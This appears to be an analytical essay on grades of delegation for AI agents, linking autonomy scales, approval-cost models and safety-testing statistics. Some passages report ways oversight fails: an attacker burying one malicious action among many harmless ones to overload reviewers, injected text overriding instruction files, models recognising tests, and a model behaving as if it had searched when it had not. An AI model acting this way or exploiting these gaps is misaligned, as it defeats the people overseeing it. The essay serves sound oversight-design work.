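# How much an AI agent may do without asking, and what evidence each degree of freedom requires

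## The four grades of delegation and the older scales of autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools as well as writing text. It edits files, runs commands, sends email and makes payments. Whoever deploys one has to decide how much it may do without asking. A person can approve every action, approve a whole group of actions at once, let the agent proceed unless someone stops it, or leave it alone and look at the results later. Engineers faced the same choice long before language models, in undersea vehicles, airliners, nuclear plants and cars, and built numbered scales of autonomy to describe it. Much of the vocabulary for AI agents still comes from those scales, though they fit agents only in part.

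### From a request to an action

A language model produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and can stop them or ask a person first. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to free up disk space in a project. The model receives the instruction and a list of the project's files, then writes a structured request that names a tool for running shell commands and gives the command to run, such as one that deletes a folder called "build". The folder is not deleted until the harness runs the command.

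The harness now compares the request with its rules. If a rule forbids the command, the harness blocks it and tells the model so in text. If a rule allows it, the harness runs it. If no rule covers it, the harness shows the programmer a permission prompt, which asks for a decision before the command runs. The prompt usually includes the raw command and buttons for "allow", "deny" and often "always allow". Once the programmer allows the command, the harness runs it and returns the output to the model, which writes its next request. One ordinary coding task can repeat this loop dozens of times.

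Users can also write "ask me before deleting anything" in an instruction file that the model reads, but the harness does not enforce this, so it works only if the model complies. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems and found that 5 of 14 policy layers relied on the model to comply in this way. Hostile text in a file or web page can override such an instruction. From here on, "grade of delegation" refers only to something the harness enforces.

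### Four grades, three questions

Three questions are enough to tell the grades apart: who decides, when the decision is made relative to the action, and what happens if the person says nothing.

Under per-action approval, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. Each approval covers one action in its final form, including the exact command, recipient or sum of money. If nobody answers the prompt, the agent doesn't act, so someone who starts a long job before lunch may come back to find that it stopped after two minutes.

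Under batched approval, a person allows a plan, a group of actions or a class of actions with one decision. This decision also comes before the actions run, often before their exact form is settled. Nothing in the batch runs until the person approves it, after which silence counts as permission for everything in it.

Under a supervisory veto, the agent acts unless a person stops it. The harness may announce an action and count down before running it, or the agent may keep working in view of someone with a stop button. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a simulator with a countdown veto. Boxes appeared up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired its weapons, and the operator could cancel. A veto is useful only if the person is watching and can understand the action in time to stop it, and if nobody is watching, the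 agent in effect has full delegation.

Under full delegation, the agent acts without anyone approving the action first, and people see results or logs afterwards. Silence has no effect because the agent has not asked a question. People can then only notice harm and repair it, where possible by rollback, which restores the state that existed before the action.

Batching covers arrangements with quite different risks. The narrowest is plan approval, in which the agent drafts a list of steps and the person accepts or changes it. Devin, a coding agent, stops once for the plan and again for the finished code changes, according to Wang and colleagues. Approval of a plan lapses when the task ends, but plans are abstract, and a step such as "remove old data" could become many different commands.

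A session-long permission covers a class of actions, such as all file edits, until the user closes the session. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot offers this. A standing rule has no end date. It may come from a configuration file or from a user clicking "always allow" to dismiss a prompt. Each such click widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any mechanism for narrowing it again. Some standing rules apply to a place instead of a kind of command. For example, OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and shows a prompt only when a command would cross the boundary.

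I would not draw a hard line between a standing rule and full delegation.

Someone did give permission, but perhaps months ago, for a command that looked harmless in another project. The older and broader the permission, the less anyone can infer from it about the action now waiting to run.

The approver can also be an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks another model's actions in place of a person. The harness sends it the pending command instead of showing the user a prompt. This is still per-action approval, but it feels like full delegation to the user because no prompt appears. A description of an agent therefore needs to state both the grade and the identity of the reviewer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly allows a machine to take the human's role, since it defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human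 or AI. The question about silence applies to automated reviewers too. If one crashes or times out, the harness must either hold the action or let it run, and somebody has to choose which.

Wang and colleagues doubt that a model can fill this role alone. Whether an action is acceptable may depend on a limit the user never stated, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead its reviewer. They write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Vendors have nonetheless begun to offer automated reviewers that approve actions in a person's place, and how often these reviewers err has to be measured.

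### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The version that Cummings and Mitchell print runs, in paraphrase, as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
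2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

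Up to level 4 the computer only advises, so delegation of action begins at level 5. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time. From level 7 upwards the human has no say beforehand. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what people learn afterwards, which affects detection delay, the time between a harmful action and its discovery, and therefore how much harm can accumulate before anyone starts a rollback.

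### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers call the two middle options management by consent and management by exception. Under consent, the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement. Under exception, it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in only to prevent or correct it. Cummings and Mitchell equate consent with level 5 and exception with level 6.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent over management by exception or full automation, and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These stated preferences do not show which arrangement is safer. Still, the pilots were judging from experience, and 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

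"Exception" also has a second meaning. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sets out five levels for nuclear plants: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. In operation by exception, the automation does everything until specified circumstances arise, and operators must then approve the critical decisions. If they don't respond, a critical action is held back, whereas in the drone study it goes ahead. A vendor who promises "management by exception" could mean either, so a buyer should ask what happens when nobody answers.

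### Driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes J3016, the scale most people know from cars. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 the system drives under defined conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions.

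J3016 sorts systems by who drives, who watches and who takes over when something goes wrong. It has no level for approval of single actions. Some cars require the driver to confirm a lane change before they make it, which is per-action approval, but such a car can be classed as level 2, like one that changes lanes unprompted. A level 2 driver has something like a standing veto, since a hand on the wheel overrides the system, but the car need not announce each manoeuvre and wait for approval. Level 3 reverses the direction of the request. The system alerts the driver when it needs help, and the danger is that the driver fails to respond.

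The standard's most useful idea for agents is the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed a feature. A shuttle limited to one campus and a taxi that drives across a whole city can both be level 4, even though the taxi has much more freedom.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents and named its levels after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, they vary only the user's involvement and keep the same model, tools and task, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

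At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or completes code on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of the work. At level 3, the user is a consultant who comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions about sources and preferences, but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4, the user is an approver who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

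"Approver" is the second most autonomous level, although the name suggests someone who checks everything. An agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy in this framework, however capable it is.

### Where the scales meet the four grades

| Grade | Sheridan and Verplank | Aviation term | SAE J3016 | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Level 5 | Management by consent | No counterpart | Operator; approver, for consequential actions |
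| Batched approval | Level 5, applied to a group | Consent, given once | No counterpart | Collaborator or consultant, where the user reviews a plan |
| Supervisory veto | Level 6 | Management by exception | Level 2, loosely | No counterpart |
| Full delegation | Levels 7 to 10 | Full automation | Levels 4 and 5 | Observer; approver, for all other actions |

Batched approval fits the older scales worst, because they describe one decision about one suggestion. They give the same level to a person who reads a single command and a person who approves a week of them at once. O'Hara and colleagues give a closer example from nuclear plants, a computerised procedure that runs a fixed sequence of steps and then stops for the operator. Even the meaning of level 5 is less settled than it looks. Cummings and Mitchell equate it with management by consent early in their paper, but later match consent most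 closely to one of their own experimental conditions, which they had placed at about level 4.

The supervisory veto matches none of the five user roles. An observer's off switch ends all the agent's activity, whereas a veto stops one action and lets the rest continue. Full delegation, by contrast, spans four of the ten levels. An agent whose every action appears in a log for its owner belongs at level 7 or 8. Levels 9 and 10 let the machine decide what its owner is told, so full delegation should not include them.

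Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing autonomy on a single line. He separates the level of automation from the level of human control and argues that a system can have a great deal of both. Staging, in which the harness holds an agent's changes apart from the real system until someone commits them, is a good example. A coding agent may write and test for hours on a separate copy of the program without asking permission, but nothing reaches the real program until a person accepts the result. The agent has full delegation over the copy and needs approval for the commit, so a single number can't describe its autonomy.

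### A grade belongs to a class of action in a setting

The agent in the staging example operates at two grades, as is normal. Wang and colleagues report that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, edits files automatically by default but shows a prompt for shell commands. This is because an editor can undo a change to a file, while a shell command can reach the network or wipe a disk. The setting matters as much as the command. The same command to delete a database can be harmless when the database is a test copy that a script rebuilds every night, but may put a small company out of business when the database holds the only record of its customers.

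Researchers studying older systems reached the same view. Cummings and Mitchell divide drone control into nested loops, with flight control innermost, then navigation, then management of the mission and its payload. They criticise earlier studies for assigning one level of automation across all the loops, because nobody can then tell which loop produced the result. J3016 likewise assigns its levels to the driving feature in use, not to the car. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask which functions to automate and how far to automate each one.

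An agent's reach is separate from its grade of delegation. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, from agency, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Removing tools can therefore make full delegation acceptable in cases where no amount of prompting would.

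Permissions for different classes of action can each look modest but together allow much more. Someone who lets an agent edit files freely and run the project's tests has in effect let it run any code, because the agent can write the code into a test. At the approver level, the user can list in advance which actions need approval, but the agent has to judge whether any other action is consequential. If it wrongly decides that one is not, it never asks for approval. Feng and colleagues count recognising consequential actions reliably among their open problems.

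### What the scales leave out

Placing an agent on one of these scales does not establish whether it should be there. J3016 assigns a level according to what a feature is designed to do, and the level does not specify a crash rate. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels classify machines by how work is divided between human and machine, but include no test that a machine must pass to move from level 5 to level 6. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* questions whether such frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide the design of highly automated systems.

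Feng and colleagues come closer to setting a requirement. They list controls that each level must have, such as a way to pass control back and forth for a collaborator or an off switch for an observer, and they propose certificates that cap an agent's level. They also sketch a test in which an evaluator runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The test measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but not what it does when it fails, and an agent that completes 95% of its tasks unaided may destroy something irreplaceable in the other 5%.

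The later version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example of this gap. A level 5 agent that can earn money entirely on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval pose similar risks, yet a safety framework might rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous because only it can earn money without approval. How much safer the click makes the level 4 agent depends on how often the person would catch a harmful action and how much harm that action would do if approved.

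## Theory: when a check is worth its cost, and how much testing shows that an agent is safe

Each request for approval takes a little of a person's time, while the harm it prevents is occasional and sometimes large. A simple loss model puts both on the same scale. It can be used to calculate what share of harmful actions a reviewer must catch for the request to be worthwhile, and how rare those actions must become before the request can be removed. Finding out whether they are that rare is a statistical problem, and it is usually harder than calculating the thresholds.

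### The break-even catch rate

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, and L the loss if it goes ahead. Averaged over many actions, each one loses p·L. Rollback recovers a share r of the loss, which leaves p·L·(1−r). A reviewer with catch rate q prevents the share q of what is left. If one review costs c, a prompt pays when

q·p·L·(1−r) > c

The break-even catch rate is therefore c divided by p·L·(1−r).

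In this example with invented numbers, an agent edits a company's customer database. Two in every 1,000 changes are harmful (p = 0.002), and each harmful change costs $5,000. A review takes half a minute of an employee who costs $60 an hour, so c is $0.50. The expected loss is $10 per action, so the break-even catch rate is 5%, and a reviewer who stops one harmful change in twenty covers the cost of asking. If backups recover 90% of the loss, the expected loss drops to $1 per action and the break-even rate rises to 50%, so a reviewer who misses most harmful changes is no longer worth the cost.

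*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents, where a person can check a field before the system accepts it. The condition uses the error rate after review instead of a catch rate, which makes it easy to count mistakes that the reviewer introduces. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because fields differ in how serious an error is and in how well people check them. An agent's permission prompts need different thresholds for different actions for the same reasons.

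Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of them and each refusal wastes $10 of work, the full cost of a review is about $0.70, and the break-even rate in the example rises from 5% to 7%. An automated reviewer that costs a cent per decision lowers the break-even rate to 0.1%, as long as it seldom refuses harmless actions.

Estimates of r deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Someone who believes that rollback recovers 99% of a loss, when it recovers 90%, underestimates the remaining loss tenfold. People also find it hard to say which actions they can undo. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a coauthor rated 148 agent tools by reversibility and matched the draft classification on only 75. This agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the coauthor approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The disagreement still suggests that r should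 come from a trial restoration rather than a label.

An agent may be dangerous even if prompting a reviewer isn't worth the cost. If the reviewer catches 3% of harmful changes and there is no rollback, the prompts cost more than they save, but without them the agent loses $10,000 a week. The inequality determines only whether to keep the prompts, and running the agent at all is worthwhile only if its work is worth more than the remaining loss.

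### The same example under each grade

Under batched approval, one review covers k actions, so it is worthwhile when q·k·p·L·(1−r) exceeds its cost. If the 1,000 changes are grouped into 50 batches of 20 and each batch takes two minutes to read, reviewing costs $100 a week instead of $500. The $400 saving is 4% of the $10,000 at stake, so batching is better than reviewing each change separately only if it lowers the catch rate by less than four percentage points. With 90% rollback, only $1,000 is at stake, and the limit rises to 40 points.

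It may well fall a long way, because a summary of 20 changes leaves out detail that a reviewer needs. Even a prompt for a single action can hide the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Under a supervisory veto, q is the chance that the person looks in time multiplied by the chance that they then notice the problem. Suppose the harness announces each action 30 seconds before it runs and the person glances at the screen every ten minutes. The chance of looking in time is 5%, and if the person recognises 60% of the harmful changes they see, q is 3%. The 240 glances in a 40-hour week cost $120 if each takes half a minute. The veto is worth that cost, even though it lets 97% of the harm through.

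The table gives the total weekly cost, which is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected loss that remains. The catch rates are assumptions, and finding the actual rates requires experiments.

| Grade | Cost of reviewing | Assumed catch rate | Total, no rollback | Total, 90% recovered | Total, 99% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | $500 | 60% | $4,500 | $900 | $540 |
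| Batched approval | $100 | 30% | $7,100 | $800 | $170 |
| Supervisory veto | $120 | 3% | $9,820 | $1,090 | $217 |
| Full delegation | $0 | 0% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

Which arrangement is cheapest depends on how much rollback can recover. Without rollback, per-action approval is cheapest by a wide margin. At 90% recovery, batching is slightly cheaper, and at 99%, letting the agent work alone is cheapest. The veto is never cheapest here, but a longer countdown would lower its cost. If each action waited ten minutes, the person would always look in time, and the veto's total cost without rollback would drop to $4,120. But 1,000 ten-minute waits add up to 167 hours a week, which is workable only if the agent has plenty of other work to do in the meantime.

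Under full delegation, the loss depends on how long the harm goes unnoticed. Say a wrong change costs a further $500 for every day it stays in the database. The loss is $5,500 if somebody finds it after a day and $8,500 if they find it after a week. With two harmful changes a week, finding each one six days sooner saves $6,000 a week, as much as the per-action reviewer in the table prevents. Delay also lowers r, since later work builds on the wrong record and the system eventually overwrites the last good backup.

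*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the spread of errors to a similar model, meant as a conceptual aid and not an estimate. Harm per action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions. When the expected harm of an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the policy with the lowest total cost leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. That share drops to 8% when harm reaches 0.8 of the review cost, and to zero when harm exceeds the review cost. The equation counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss some, the case for reviewing everything is weaker.

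### When the catch rate falls as prompts multiply

So far we have assumed that q is fixed for a given reviewer. If people read less carefully the more they have to read, each prompt also takes attention away from all the others.

Suppose a reviewer handles 500 prompts a week, 0.2% of which involve harmful actions, and catches 40% of those actions. Each further prompt lowers the catch rate by a tenth of a percentage point. One more prompt catches 0.0008 harmful actions on average (0.4 × 0.002), but it also causes the reviewer to miss an average of 0.001 that they would have caught among the first 500 (500 × 0.002 × 0.001). The extra prompt therefore makes the system less safe, even if the reviewer's time is free.

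*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect on 125 coding-agent actions. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, but only 42% did when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The miss rates are also high partly because the guard was weak and the set was deliberately weighted towards hard cases.

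Some evidence suggests that real reviewers change in this direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, although better code or well-founded trust could explain part of the rise.

The effect of removing prompts depends on which ones are removed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared prompting policies under several assumed rates of fatigue and found that their ranking changed with the rate assumed. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones were those that mattered. In the database example, suppose a filter selects 100 of the 1,000 changes, and these include half of all the harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful changes in that group prevents $4,500 of loss a week for $50 of effort. A reviewer who read all 1,000 changes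 would have to catch 45% of the harmful ones to prevent the same loss.

The reviewer's own incentives may lower q further, because the reviewer has to spend a tedious half minute on the check while the company bears the $5,000 loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is rational, even for a careful person, when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. It proposes making checks take less time and effort, since the amount of human judgement available does not grow when a fleet of agents produces more work.

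Small changes in the assumed quality of human review can determine what a company may deploy. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for sending an agent's cases to people. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 policies sent every case to a person, so they met their target only by never letting the agent act alone.

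### Three divided by n

The model assumes that p is known. A harmful action that happens twice in 1,000 times will soon turn up in testing, but one that happens once in 100,000 probably won't, so the tester has to draw conclusions from not having seen it.

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

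Under the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 29,956 by Kaur's exact calculation. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 trials in total.

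Even a perfect reviewer is not worth the cost once p is below c/(L·(1−r)). By the rule, showing that p is that low takes about 3·L·(1−r)/c clean trials, a number that grows in proportion to the loss that rollback cannot recover. In the database example without rollback, the threshold is $0.50/$5,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the company needs about 30,000 clean changes, thirty weeks of the agent's work, before it can drop the prompt on grounds of cost. If rollback recovers 90% of the loss, the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 clean changes are enough.

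In the classic application, *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of test driving would show that self-driving cars are reliable. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

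This is the easiest case because it allows no deaths. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and an improvement of only 5% takes 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock's results show that common accidents require much less testing. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one is enough, and the fleet could drive that in two months. Software agents can be tested faster than cars because thousands of copies can run at once in sandboxes. Thirty thousand clean trials take modest work for a short task that a script can check, but a great deal for a task that takes a day and needs an expert to mark it.

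In a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list, a reliability researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. The researcher argues that every developer takes precautions that give some confidence in the car before it is driven, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Starting from that earlier confidence can shorten the test. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a clean record depends heavily on how much was justified before the driving began.

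Kaur examines the choice of 95%, which does not depend on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a regulator regards releasing an unsafe system as 100 times worse than a needless delay, and starts out undecided between failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. By Kaur's figures, the regulator needs 92,097 trials without a failure to favour the lower rate strongly enough to allow release.

In practice, developers rarely see a clean record. They find a failure, fix it and carry on testing, and they want to know when to stop. Restarting the count after each failure and reporting the first clean run would be misleading, since even a bad agent will eventually have a clean run by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results. It bounds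 the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure not seen before. On a dataset of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had labelled the failures, that chance started near 15% and fell slowly. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it was below 10%. That threshold is still far above 1 in 10,000, and the slow fall suggests that coding agents fail in a great many different ways.

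### What breaks the calculation

**Rare, severe losses.** If the possible loss is $5 million instead of $5,000, and its chance is 2 in a million instead of 2 in 1,000, the expected loss is still $10 per action and the break-even catch rate is still 5%. But the company needs 1.5 million clean trials to show that the rate is that low, and one failure may bankrupt it before its losses average out. More generally, Li and colleagues state that if an undetectably rare event can do unbounded harm, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm. For losses of this kind, I would give the average very little weight and start from the largest loss the company could survive.

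**Correlated errors.** Thirty thousand actions from 300 long sessions are not independent trials, because one misunderstanding at the start of a session can affect everything after it. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of actions by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of actions per session and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same session. With 100 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 actions count as about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate for rare events, though correlation clearly raises the bound.

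Correlated errors also weaken layers of review. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they both missed the same actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes this point about safety layers whose failures are coupled because they run on the same underlying model.

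**Attackers.** A failure rate measured on ordinary work is an average over that work, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the agent fail, and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Risk grows faster over repeated attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous four-step task in which the agent failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that can save files between sessions is closer to the second case.

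The attacker can also try to overload the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

A test with no failures bounds an agent's failure rate on the tasks in the test. Kaur notes that it places no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the two, because failures may occur in situations the test hardly covers. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group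 of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

**A new model version.** Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how well conversations with an older model can be used to predict a new model's misbehaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the rates in the replies users received. Across several releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

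For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by half or more. An old model's record is a fair guide where the new model behaves similarly, but nobody knows in advance where that is. Williams and colleagues add that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. A fivefold error is tolerable when the measured rate is a hundredth of the permitted one, but not when it is only just below it.

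Moving an agent from approval to delegation also changes the system under test, even if the model stays the same. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing logs can establish about such a change. Replaying a log can show what a stricter rule would have stopped, if nothing else changes and the agent does not know about the new rule. The log must also record when any harm occurred, or nobody can tell whether the stop would have come in time.

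Loosening a rule is harder because logs kept under per-action approval show which actions people refused, but not what the agent would have done next had those actions run. Zhao and colleagues therefore require new runs, past cases that match closely, or worst-case bounds for a looser rule. They found a related problem in a sandbox experiment on rules that refuse an action and let the agent try something else. Their log of 7,200 episodes contained no refusals, so they could not use it to determine whether either of two such rules was acceptable. They were able to determine this by restarting only the blocked episodes from saved states, which took half as many agent calls as a live test.

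### Shortcuts, and what each assumes

A weaker safety claim takes less testing to support. The number of clean trials needed is about 3·L·(1−r)/c, so reducing the possible loss reduces the number of trials in the same proportion.

A cap on loss does this most directly. If the harness refuses any payment above $50, and a review still costs $0.50, the threshold failure rate is 1 in 100 and 300 clean trials suffice. The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, since 1,000 bad payments of $50 cost $50,000. It also has to cover the kind of loss that occurs, since a spending limit doesn't limit the harm from a leaked customer list.

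Limits on scope remove whole classes of action, so nobody has to estimate how often those actions go wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits in which a sandbox sits inside restrictions on files, network access, request rates and budget. The outer limits still hold if an inner one fails. Relying on these limits assumes that the agent cannot change or get around them, and that whoever wrote them thought of indirect routes, such as code the agent writes into a test.

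Forecasting can use a small test to estimate the risk across many more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when no sampled answer shows it. They then extrapolate from the ten worst queries to the worst one expected in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. That is good enough for an early warning, but too coarse to certify a rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones, so its forecasts don't cover a determined attacker.

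Staged release collects the evidence in real use while little is at stake. The company in the example could begin with records where a mistake costs at most $500. After 3,000 clean changes, it could drop the prompts for those records but keep the prompts for the $5,000 records until it had 30,000 clean changes there. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies for cars, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, because testing cannot establish beforehand whether the cars are safe.

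This works only if people discover failures before the next stage begins. If they notice only half of them, a clean record of n trials supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. Counting trials from an early stage towards a later one also assumes that behaviour on low-stakes records predicts behaviour on high-stakes ones. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the company must decide how many of its clean trials still count. Williams and colleagues' 21-fold error is a reason to carry over few of them for any action that rollback cannot repair.

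## Remote vehicles: experiments on consent and veto, and the practice of robotaxi fleets

The catch rates in the database example were assumptions. Researchers have measured some in experiments on remotely operated vehicles, where a drone operator faces much the same choice between approval and veto as the owner of an AI agent. The experiments are small and don't agree on which is better. Robotaxi companies have gone further in practice, with a few dozen people helping thousands of vehicles, but they disclose little about how well this works.

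### Twelve people with four drones each

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, each participant supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. Every drone started with a workable plan. The participant had to keep the drones on schedule, steer them around new threats and follow changes in orders. The 12 participants, who were students and military personnel, trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then did two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

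The software came in four versions, and each participant used only one. The manual version showed the schedule as a table, and the "passive" version showed it as a coloured timeline. The "active" version added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. In these three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons. The "super active" version armed and fired them automatically unless the operator used the countdown veto.

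Only three people used each version, so one unusually good or bad operator could change a group's result. In the quiet session, the four versions scored about the same. In the busy session, the veto version scored significantly higher than the active version, but not significantly higher than the plain table or the timeline. Across both sessions, differences at least as large as those observed would turn up about 8% of the time if the versions were equally good (p = 0.076), and researchers usually want less than 5%.

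Cummings and Mitchell attribute the active version's poor result to its warnings. Operators could ask headquarters to postpone a strike, and the warnings led them to try rearranging the whole schedule while neglecting drones that needed immediate attention. The experiment compared a veto with manual firing, and no version required operators to approve a shot that the software had proposed, so it provides little evidence about the effect of requiring approval.

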